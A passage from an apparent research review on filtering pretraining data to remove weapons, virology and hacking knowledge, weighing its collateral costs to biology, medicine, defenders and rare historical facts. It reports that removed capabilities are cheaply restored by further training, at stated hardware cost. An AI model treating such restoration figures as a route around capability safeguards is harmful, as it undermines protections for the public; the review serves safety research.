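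O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the documents that the weak filter removed in midtraining with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. This is a sensible way to protect adjacent subjects, though a developer might not do it, and it may partly explain why the weak filter did better on MMLU than the strong one. The result therefore shows the combined effect of removing some science and adding other science, not the effect of removal alone.

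### Choosing a filter on the tests that later clear it

Anthropic's experiments give more direct evidence that filtering harms adjacent subjects first. Chen and colleagues trained matched pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on text from which a classifier had removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They varied the classifier's threshold for removing a document and measured how much target knowledge and harmless ability remained at each setting. An overly aggressive filter mainly reduced performance in natural science, which they tested with the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU.

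At the selected threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. None of the harmless measures, which also covered MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and code, fell significantly. In mathematics, filtering seemed to hurt at some thresholds and help at others. There is no obvious reason why removing text about weapons would do both, so the swings more likely reflect chance variation between training runs.

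That variation matters because of how the researchers chose the filter. They plotted WMDP scores against natural-science scores for three candidates, kept the one with the best trade-off, and appear to have picked the threshold from the same curves. They then reported the natural-science score at that threshold as evidence that the filter did no harm. Using the same test to choose a filter and to check it for harm tends to make the filter look better than it is.

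Suppose filtering lowers natural science scores by 2 points at every threshold, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A developer who trains ten filtered models and keeps the one with the best science score will see an average gain of 0.3 points, because the best of ten runs is typically about 2.3 points above the average. A second model trained at the same threshold would probably show the 2-point loss. Testing the chosen model on new questions wouldn't correct the error, because a lucky run can produce a model that really is slightly better at science. To detect the loss, the developer would have to train a new pair of models at the chosen threshold.

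Choosing a filter by its benchmark score can also fit the filter to the benchmark's content. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless examples by answering MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, and a version without safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The same two benchmarks therefore influenced both the choice of classifier and the final measurement of harm and benefit. A filter that kept textbook chemistry but removed pages on pesticide poisoning could score well at both stages.

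Classifiers' results on the synthetic documents also poorly predicted how well a filter would work. The best classifier on those documents, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used it to recheck documents that a smaller model had flagged. Models trained on data filtered in these two steps scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

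There are good reasons not to dismiss their result as a product of selection. They published the curves for all the thresholds they tried, and filtering didn't seem to hurt four of the five harmless measures, a pattern that one lucky run couldn't produce. They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. But they chose a mild filter, which left two-thirds of the model's measurable target knowledge in place. They found that harsher filters damaged performance in natural science, which suggests that a developer who wanted to remove most of the target knowledge would have to accept a larger loss.

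### Removing words instead of documents

A finer filter might improve this trade-off. Rathi and Radford tested this by trying to remove medicine while preserving biology, the adjacent subject. Their definition of medicine includes diagnosis and treatment, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology. It excludes public health, psychiatry, and any biochemistry or genetics with no medical connection. The definition therefore counts some material that many biologists use every day as medicine.

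One study trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and measured their loss on medical and biological text. For any given rise in medical loss, the models trained with token filtering had lower biology loss than those trained with document filtering. Comparing the two methods at equal effect on medical text, the filter's target, gives stronger evidence than comparing a single pair of models.

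The composition of web documents helps explain the advantage of token filtering. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, deleting them would also remove non-medical text amounting to about 9% of the corpus. Medical words also appeared in many unflagged documents, since only 23% of all documents contained none. If an article on bats includes a paragraph on rabies, a document filter must delete or keep the whole article, while a token filter can suppress only that paragraph.

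Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI trained on English documents but that learned some basic French from short phrases in them. A document filter strict enough to catch every short passage about medicine would also remove a great deal of harmless text.

Rathi and Radford also trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect changes with size. Filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On multiple-choice questions, the models with token filtering did slightly worse than the unfiltered one in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities.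 They did worse in medicine than the model with document filtering, but about as well on everything Rathi and Radford wanted to keep.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, stricter filters made models worse in general at every size tested. They argue that a sufficiently large model can tolerate an inaccurate filter, because a strict threshold removes nearly all the medical text but leaves enough of the rest to learn from. The larger models they tested did come closer to combining high medical loss with low loss elsewhere.

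Their biology test may also miss some of the capability the model loses. Before measuring loss on biology papers, they removed the medical tokens, using the same method that had produced the filter's training labels. This helps separate the two subjects, but it could also hide damage to biology. If the method marks the names of immune cells as medical, for example, the filter would stop the model from learning to predict names that biologists need, and the test would leave those names out.

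### Training against the flagged text

After filtering, a model can still learn about the target from whatever the filter missed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore adds a training step to counter this learning. Its target is also medicine, and its models have 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. It first removes the documents that a classifier ranks as most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the most medical documents, to make the model worse at predicting them.

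This suppression makes medical knowledge harder to restore. In the largest model, an attacker needs 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring medical loss down to the unfiltered model's level, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone. That is still a small amount of text, and attackers eventually defeated every method tested.

Glarou and Jaggi's comparison is especially useful for subjects close to the filtered one because they publish separate figures for biology. To avoid floor effects in their small models, they measure the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, which can change even when accuracy doesn't. All figures except the percentages are changes from an unfiltered model of the same size. General loss is the loss on ordinary web text.

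| Parameters | Method | General loss | Biology answers | Medical answers | Biology rise as a share of the medical rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document filtering | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 35% |
| | Token filtering | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 | 33% |
| | Document filtering and suppression | +0.02 | +1.01 | +3.94 | 26% |
| 224 million | Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 24% |
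| | Token filtering | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 | 25% |
| | Document filtering and suppression | +0.03 | +0.73 | +4.19 | 17% |
| 521 million | Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 29% |
| | Token filtering | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 | 28% |
| | Document filtering and suppression | +0.04 | +0.70 | +4.79 | 15% |
| 1.03 billion | Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 35% |
| | Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 33% |
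| | Document filtering and suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 14% |

Plain document filtering slightly improved general loss at every model size but made biology results clearly worse. A developer who reported only general loss would have missed the damage. Glarou and Jaggi measured general loss on documents that would have passed the filter, which made it poorly suited to detecting the damage. On the other MMLU subjects, the change for document filtering was between −0.10 and +0.03, and the biology figures were well outside that range. Each figure comes from a single pretraining run, but the effect had the same direction at all four sizes and didn't shrink as the models grew.

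In the smallest model, the loss on abstracts of biology papers rose 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the loss on medical papers, depending on the training algorithm. The abstracts may contain more technical terms, which could explain the difference even if the model didn't lose more knowledge of biology than of medicine. The increases show that the damage wasn't confined to exam questions.

These results seem to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding of little or no decline in biology, but the difference in measurement probably explains much of the conflict. Rathi and Radford counted correct answers on a few hundred biology questions, and a model can give the right answer a lower probability without changing its choice. A large rise in loss might therefore have little practical effect in a small model, but it could matter more in a more capable model that relies on such knowledge more often.

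The table also complicates the case for token filtering. In each model, the rise in biology loss was about the same share of the medical loss under token filtering as under document filtering. If false positives caused most of the damage to biology, a finer filter should have lowered that share. The similarity is consistent with much of the damage coming from facts that the two subjects share, although errors in labelling tokens could have the same effect. Rathi and Radford's comparison is still the better test of the two methods, because they varied the strictness of both and compared them at equal medical loss. Glarou and Jaggi set the strictness of their token filter to match the general loss of the suppressed models, not the medical loss of the document filter.

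Suppression did the least damage to biology relative to its effect on medicine. In the largest model, adding it to document filtering increased the rise in medical loss from 1.27 to 4.09, but the rise in biology loss only from 0.44 to 0.59. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that the damage is concentrated on medicine and that the separation improves with model size. Part of the improvement at the largest size may come from the smaller suppression steps they used there to protect general performance.

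Classifier errors do more harm with this method than with ordinary filtering. If a filter wrongly flags a page about plant hormones, the model only misses the chance to learn from it. If that page ends up in the suppression set, training also makes the model worse at predicting it. Glarou and Jaggi point out this risk and reduce it by suppressing only the documents their classifier ranks highest. But they didn't test how the damage changes with the classifier's accuracy, and they leave open how well the method would work on a target harder to recognise than medicine.

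The damage to biology depended heavily on one detail of the training setup. Training algorithms adjust a model's parameters using running averages of recent updates, and Glarou and Jaggi normally keep separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used one shared set in a model of 224 million parameters, loss on biology abstracts rose by 54.10 instead of 2.02. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give a total loss of 11.5, so this model predicted biology text far worse than random guessing would. General loss was 0.09 above the unfiltered model's in both cases.

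## Legitimate uses of the knowledge that is removed on purpose

Even a filter that left neighbouring subjects intact would remove knowledge that people also use for legitimate work. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses infect cells, and network defenders need to know how attackers break into computers. Researchers who evaluate filters count the loss of this knowledge as success.

Chen and colleagues present the drop in WMDP scores as evidence that their filter worked, and O'Brien and colleagues interpret low WMDP-Bio scores the same way. But WMDP-Bio includes questions about viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells. When a filtered model gets one of these questions wrong, its safety result improves, even though a gene therapist might have needed the answer.

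A developer may reasonably decide that the added safety is worth the loss of some legitimate uses. But a lower score on WMDP-Bio doesn't show how much of the lost knowledge would have helped attackers and how much would have helped doctors. To estimate the loss to doctors, the developer would have to test a matched pair of models on legitimate tasks, such as choosing a vector for a gene therapy or interpreting a test for drug resistance.

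There is demand for AI with knowledge of viruses. SIB's *Epidemic preparedness boost with new AI-generated knowledge on virus proteins* describes a public collection made with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The collection gives researchers and drug developers predicted structures for nearly 7,800 viral proteins and models of how proteins interact in 2,800 human-infecting viruses and their relatives, up from a handful.

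### Protein models trained without viruses

The most detailed evidence on what such users could lose comes from protein models. Researchers write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. ESM-2, a widely used family of models, learns by filling in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several at AISI, trained models of this design from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They started from about 50 million protein sequences and tried four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did and more.

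| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses, and other proteins that closely resemble theirs | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers used tiers 4 and 5 only for testing. These tiers cover human pathogens on official biosecurity control lists and influenza A. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained only an unfiltered model and models with the tier 1 and tier 0 filters.

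They compared the models on three tasks. The first is the training task, predicting a hidden amino acid, which they scored by loss. In the second, the model ranks mutations of a protein from most to least harmful to its function, and the researchers compare its ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Vaccine designers can use such rankings to anticipate which mutations a virus would survive, and so could someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. The last task is to predict which amino acids touch when the protein folds, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain.

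The table shows how the tier 1 filter changed results on viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Loss (nats) | Correlation on 31 mutation assays | Precision on long-range contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | no material fall |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | no material fall |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 points |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 points |
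| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 points |

On non-viral proteins, the filter changed loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, and an equivalence test with a 0.02-nat margin confirmed that the difference was negligible. Correlations on the 186 non-viral mutation assays changed by less than 0.009, and contact prediction improved by 0.60 points at 3 billion parameters.

Virologists lose more from filtering as models get larger because the filtered models miss most of the benefit of scale on viral mutations. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on these mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On non-viral mutations, the two improved almost equally. A developer who tested the filter only on small models would have found almost no effect.

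Averages might still hide some damage to non-viral proteins. The tier 0 filter removes about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, roughly 4% of the total, because they resemble viral ones. In the 650-million-parameter model, this filter raised average loss on non-viral proteins by 0.002 nats. If the whole increase came from the proteins that resemble viral ones, their loss would have risen by about 0.05 nats, a modest but real drop in model performance for anyone who studies them.

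### Which viruses the model lost

Performance fell clearly on the target domain and hardly at all elsewhere, so this is an excellent filter on the usual measures. But the damage within the target domain was very uneven. At 650 million parameters, the tier 1 filter raised loss by 0.361 nats on human-infecting viruses that aren't on the biosecurity lists, but by only 0.070 on listed pathogens other than influenza A and 0.008 on influenza A. The unlisted human viruses accounted for 82% of the total rise.

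One family, Retroviridae, supplied 926 of the 5,161 viral test sequences but accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss at 3 billion parameters. That works out to a rise of roughly 0.75 nats per retroviral sequence and 0.05 per sequence from other viruses. A rise of 0.75 nats means the model typically gives the correct amino acid about half the probability it gave before.

Mutation-effect prediction shows a similar pattern. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retroviral assays, which account for about half of the total fall across all 31. Retroviridae is the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues are confident of a decline. The correlation fell almost as much, by 0.294, for Flaviviridae, which includes the dengue and Zika viruses. That family has only three assays, so the fall could be due to chance. The correlation fell by only 0.018 on the nine assays for the influenza family.

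Retroviruses such as HIV are important in medicine. Many HIV drugs block enzymes that the virus needs to copy itself. Mutations in those enzymes can make the drugs fail, so doctors test for them when choosing a treatment. Gene therapists use vectors derived from HIV, without the genes it needs to reproduce, to insert new genes into patients' blood stem cells. Some cancer treatments use the same kind of vector to alter immune cells. None of the three tasks measures knowledge of drug resistance or vector design directly, so the practical loss to these users is unknown.

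The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins better than those of any other family, so their performance had the most room to decline there. They may have predicted influenza A proteins poorly, and ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins in general. Filtering might hurt a stronger model more on the listed pathogens. In this experiment, though, the filter did most of its damage on retroviruses, a medically important family, and very little on the viruses that biosecurity officials worry about most.

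A narrower filter might avoid some of this damage. When the researchers removed only some virus families at 650 million parameters, the damage stayed largely within those families, so a developer might be able to remove the listed pathogens and keep the retroviruses. The researchers did not train such a model, and given the small effect on listed pathogens, it is unclear how much safety it would gain.

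### What it costs to restore the lost ability

Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. The most expensive case was language modelling at 3 billion parameters, which took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a common AI training chip, and cost $47 to $79. Restoring mutation-effect prediction at the same size took roughly a third as much computing. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on viruses raised non-viral loss by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which was more than the filter had raised it but far less than the reduction in viral loss.

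By these figures, the safeguard does less harm to legitimate users but also gives less protection. A virology laboratory or an attacker with the model's weights, the public sequences and someone able to train models can restore the lost capability for less than many laboratory supplies cost. A hospital without machine-learning staff may still lack it.

Some of the lost skill can be recovered without viral data. Further training the tier 0 model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins alone raised its average correlation on a set of viral assays from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, which implies that the unfiltered model scored about 0.26 and that the filter had removed a little under half of its skill on these assays.

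The models needed data from a virus family to perform well on it, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to such data as well. This would make it harder for attackers to restore the removed capability, but legitimate laboratories would also need permission to get sequences that are now public.

### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Evo 2 and ESM3-open, both released for others to use, have similar exclusions in their training data. Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, including viruses of crops and livestock as well as human ones. In the protein collection, more than half of the sequences from such virus families come from families with no known human host. Removing them affects plant pathologists and vets, even if the developer's main concern is human disease.

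The evidence on these models is more limited than the evidence from the ESM-2 experiments. As Maiwald and colleagues report, ESM3-open's developers found that excluding data from its training made mutation-effect prediction much worse on viral proteins and hardly changed it on others. For Evo 2, other researchers showed that training on excluded genomes improves some dual-use abilities (those with both helpful and harmful uses). This shows the model can learn more about these viruses, but not how much ability it lost because of the exclusion.

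AISI published its account of the protein experiments in October 2026, after both models were released. The results give a reason to expect similar losses in these models, though their design and data differ from ESM-2's.

### Hacking and defence in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model also from October 2026, was getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Maier reports that the company traced this to security material in the midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept its general coding tasks.

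Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must find a way to run code of its choice on the target. Within three attempts, a version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81.0%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The released model is still much better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

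Maier rightly calls this a rare with-and-without comparison, but it is the only one in his account, and he gives no corresponding figure for defensive work. Defensive tests could include finding flaws in old code, repairing them without breaking the program, or recognising an attack in a server's logs. The published coding scores don't supply that figure. Kimi lists 65.7% for the released model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, but a single score can't show whether the removal lowered it.

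This omission matters because Moonshot defends open weights partly on the grounds that they help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). Testing the model on this kind of work would show whether the removal weakened that benefit.

The loss to defenders could be smaller than 9.5 points, because they can often repair a flaw without writing a working exploit. It could also be larger for some tasks, because security teams write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious and read accounts of past attacks to learn what to look for. China's draft export controls, which the same report describes, would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware but only restrict tools that help people discover vulnerabilities, a distinction that a hacking score doesn't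 show.

### Giving the knowledge to the people who need it

Removed knowledge can be valuable even if few people need it. Most chatbot users never ask for details of how viruses spread, but a small vaccine team that needs them can benefit millions of people. More people need cybersecurity knowledge, because almost every organisation that runs software has to defend it.

If the legitimate users are few, a developer could instead check who they are and give them a more capable model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) treats separately trained models as the gold standard for this, because a model that never saw the restricted text is hard to misuse. But this is expensive, since a developer who wants to offer general users, virologists and security teams different combinations of knowledge has to train and run a model for each combination. Training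 one filtered model and then training copies of it on the restricted text avoids some of the expense, but the developer still has to run every copy.

Gradient routing needs only one training run, because it confines the restricted knowledge to parameters that the developer can keep for trusted users and delete for everyone else. A gradient is the set of adjustments that training would make to the parameters after reading a piece of text, and gradient routing controls which parameters receive those adjustments. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It works as follows:

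1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the target domain.
2. When the model reads text labelled as target material, training updates only the reserved part.
3. When it reads text labelled as harmless, training switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. When it reads text with an uncertain label, training updates the whole network as usual.
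5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero to remove the target knowledge.

An earlier form of gradient routing blocked some of the signals that the rest of the network needs in order to learn, which did more damage to retained knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, so the model needs more compute to reach the same loss on the subjects it retains. This slowdown affects every user, including those who never ask about biology. In a separate test, they trained a model on English and Spanish stories and then removed its Spanish. Its English loss was also higher than with ordinary filtering.

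In return, SGTM is less affected by labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With SGTM, the reserved part already specialises in biology and tends to absorb much of what an unlabelled article teaches. On Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than two ordinary filters did at any given level of general knowledge, and also at any given level of knowledge in related subjects such as medicine and chemistry. The method may therefore protect adjacent domains better than filtering, but it makes training more expensive.

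Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several domains with GRAM, which adds a small removable module for each. They trained models of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With the right module switched on, the model did about as well in that domain as a separate model whose filtered training data still included it. Switching on all four modules didn't weaken the model's performance in virology, so a laboratory could have both virology and cybersecurity. Supporting five combinations took a fifth of the compute needed to train a separate filtered model for each.

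GRAM also slightly weakened the knowledge that everyone keeps. In an experiment with children's stories, the shared part of the model performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 94% of the computing, compared with 96% for separate filtered models. When the researchers spread the restricted stories over as many as 20 modules, the figure was about 88%. Imperfect labels also weaken the safeguard. With only half of the data labelled, the 800-million-parameter model without the relevant module still predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computing. Ordinary filtering left more of this ability, equivalent to 85% of the computing.

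No one has yet shown that either method can support a real assistant for trusted users. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives post-training, and they measured loss, not success at laboratory or security work. They also point out that clean separation may be impossible by any method when harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily. If harmful and useful work require the same facts, a module can restrict who uses those facts but can't make the facts safe.

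Access control also depends on someone deciding whom to trust. An established laboratory will pass such a check more easily than a student, a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains important free software. A trusted user can also misuse the model or lose control of an account. A developer releasing open weights would have to remove the restricted modules first, so users who depend on running the model themselves would not benefit. It may also be possible to copy restricted tools, which could undermine controls on the originals. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether coding agents can recreate biological tools from limited public information.

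A cheaper option is to put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered language models can use biology passages they are given, so a clinician could supply a paper on a viral vector and ask questions about it. This works best for people who already know which document they need. A model trained without the subject is less likely to recognize that a patient's symptoms suggest a rare infection, or that an unfamiliar piece of code resembles a known attack. The option isn't available for standard ESM-2 models, which read one protein sequence at a time. Some newer protein models look up related sequences, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that this may give them information about excluded viruses. That information would help both vaccine designers and attackers.

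## Rare facts

A filter can erase individual facts while leaving a model's knowledge of the subject largely intact. For example, a model may know a great deal about epidemics but not which doctor first reported a particular outbreak, because the filter removed the only three pretraining documents that named the doctor.

### Recall and the number of supporting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on how many pretraining documents support it. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The count is rough, since only 33% of the documents they sampled contained enough information to answer the question, but it still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM,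 an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents supported the answer and more than 55% when 10,000 did, a gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

People who were given the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents supporting a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many supporting documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong, so removing rare facts from a small model's training data can look harmless.

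Around the same time, Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found a similar relation using Wikipedia page popularity instead of document counts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) extends the finding to other languages. In the open model OLMo, the chance of correct recall rises roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency.

More recent models can learn a lot from a single document. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, whose training corpus is public, on four-option questions about people, places and other entities whose names appear exactly once in the corpus. They compared the results with those for questions about frequent names and about events after the model's release.

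| Parameters | Names that appear once | Frequent names | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 54% | 87% | 33–34% |
| 13 billion | 61% | 88% | 36–38% |
| 32 billion | 68% | 92% | 44% |

The models could not have read about the later events, yet they beat the 25% expected from random guessing, probably by ruling out implausible options. If the largest model could also get 44% of the once-mentioned facts right without knowing them, its score of 68% implies that it knew about 43% of them. If it could get only 25% right, it knew about 58%. The estimate is rough because the two sets of questions differ, and Ye and colleagues kept only questions about later events that the models had failed to answer without options. They also counted mentions by exact match, which misses other spellings of a name. But a large model does seem to learn many facts that appear in only one document, so deleting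 such documents can meaningfully reduce what it knows.

### The chance of losing every source

Suppose a filter removes a random 8.42% of documents, the share that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed from their pretraining data. A fact with one supporting document then has an 8.42% chance of disappearing from the corpus. A fact with three disappears only if the filter removes all three, which has a probability of 0.0842³, or about 0.06%. On this calculation, filtering would remove few facts that have more than one source.

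Real filters don't choose at random. Documents about the same person, outbreak, crime or war share names and technical terms, so a filter that flags one of them will probably flag the others. If it always removes or keeps them together, a fact with three sources is no safer than a fact with one, and the risk stays at 8.42%. For a subject close to the filter's target, the risk can be far higher:

| Supporting documents | Random removal of 8.42% | Same rate, all removed or kept together | Filter removes 90% of the subject | Filter removes 99% of the subject |
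|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.42% | 8.42% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 8.42% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 8.42% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | almost 0 | 8.42% | 4% | 74% |

The last two columns assume that the filter's decisions on different documents within the subject are independent. Shared wording between documents would raise these figures too.

The total share of documents removed is therefore a poor measure of how many facts are lost. In a corpus divided into twenty subjects of equal size, a filter that removes 90% of the documents in one subject and about 4% in the rest also removes 8.42% overall. It erases 73% of the three-source facts in that subject and almost none elsewhere. The average loss across all subjects is 3.7%, about 60 times the loss from random removal.

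Facts that keep some of their sources can still become harder to recall. On BLOOM's curve, losing nine documents in ten would cost about 10 points of accuracy. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide a second estimate. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored each reference for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted this relation:

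quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. A tenfold drop in *S* would lower a quality score from 0.50 to 0.39, close to the estimate from BLOOM. But both estimates come from comparing common topics with rare ones, and filtering a topic may not have the same effect as the topic being naturally rare.

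The surviving documents may also use a different name than the user does. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same thing, such as Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Small changes in spelling had little effect, but aliases and abbreviations often turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If a blocklist contains a poison's common name but not its chemical name, the model might learn a fact about the poison but fail to recall it when a user asks about it by its common name.

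### Epidemics, poisons, atrocities and banned movements

O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical writing about the economic and social effects of COVID-19 was a common source of false positives for their biology filter. So many documents discuss COVID-19 that a model would almost certainly still learn the main facts. A local outbreak from the 1950s might appear in only a few dozen documents, most of which would name the pathogen and explain how it spread, using terms that a biological weapons filter looks for. Removing those documents would also remove the names of the town, the victims and the officials who hid the outbreak.

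The history of poisons has the same problem. An account of a poisoning trial usually names the substance and describes the dose and symptoms, so a chemical weapons filter may flag it. A historian may want only the date of the trial or the name of the defendant, but a document-level filter removes these along with the rest of the text.

For facts about atrocities and banned movements, the greater risk comes from filters for toxic or hateful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes several kinds, including word lists that flag any sentence with a listed word, trained toxicity classifiers, and lists of blocked websites. Such filters may remove a survivor's testimony because it repeats the guards' slurs, or a historian's work because it quotes a movement's manifesto at length. Blocking a website removes all its pages, so if the list includes an archive of a movement's leaflets, every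 fact found only there is lost. Rewriting can also drop facts, as when Maini and colleagues' model turned a page about the Duluth lynchings into a general lesson for a child.

Governments can use the same methods to remove political facts on purpose. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that keyword filters make it fairly easy to remove particular historical events from pretraining data, while removing a viewpoint takes a more sophisticated classifier. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article reporting that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but post-training could also cause these refusals, so they don't show that the models lack the facts.

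Ball and Hackemann also cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state control had already shaped the available training text. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one wouldn't reveal this kind of gap, since both would have been trained on the same censored web.

### Refilling the corpus

Tice and colleagues replaced the text they removed with repeats of documents they had kept. Their filtered pretraining corpus had 500 billion tokens, but only 453.5 billion were unique, so about 9% of the corpus was repeated text. O'Brien and colleagues likewise trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the filtered data.

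Repeating retained documents keeps the amount of training equal and may strengthen the facts they contain. In Tice and colleagues' corpus, a retained document had roughly a one in ten chance of appearing again. But repetition can't restore a fact if every document containing it was removed.

Substitute documents add variety, but they may not replace the rare facts that the filter removed. The scientific documents that O'Brien and colleagues substituted in midtraining may help the model with biology in general, but they are unlikely to include the name of the doctor who first reported a particular outbreak. To keep that fact in the training data, a developer would have to find or write another document that includes it.

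Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, present evidence that repeating the remaining text doesn't fully make up for what a filter discards. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it, repeating each as often as needed. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version, despite containing a lot of junk. The filters selected for quality, not safety, and kept only 2% to 50% of the text, so training involved far more repetition than in a typical safety study. With only 9% repetition, the effect on average loss would probably be small, and a developer could report unchanged perplexity for a model that had lost many rare facts.

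### What filtering studies have tested

Studies of safety filtering have hardly tested knowledge of rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford chose tests that don't focus on it. Tice and colleagues included PopQA, but their models scored close to the floor, and its questions have little to do with the text about AI that their filter removed.

No controlled study at a useful scale has tested whether an unfiltered model knows rare facts better than an otherwise identical model trained after a safety filter removed the sources of those facts. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues comes closest, but they chose which documents to delete by looking up the answers to trivia questions, and their model was too weak on rare facts to show much of a loss. The risk that filtering weakens a model's knowledge of the history of epidemics or atrocities is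 therefore inferred from how filters choose documents and how models learn facts, and nobody has measured its size.

Researchers could run a first test without training a new model, because O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models along with the training data. The test would be to question both models about facts that appear only in the removed documents. A larger pair of models would be more informative, because the unfiltered model would know more of the rare facts.

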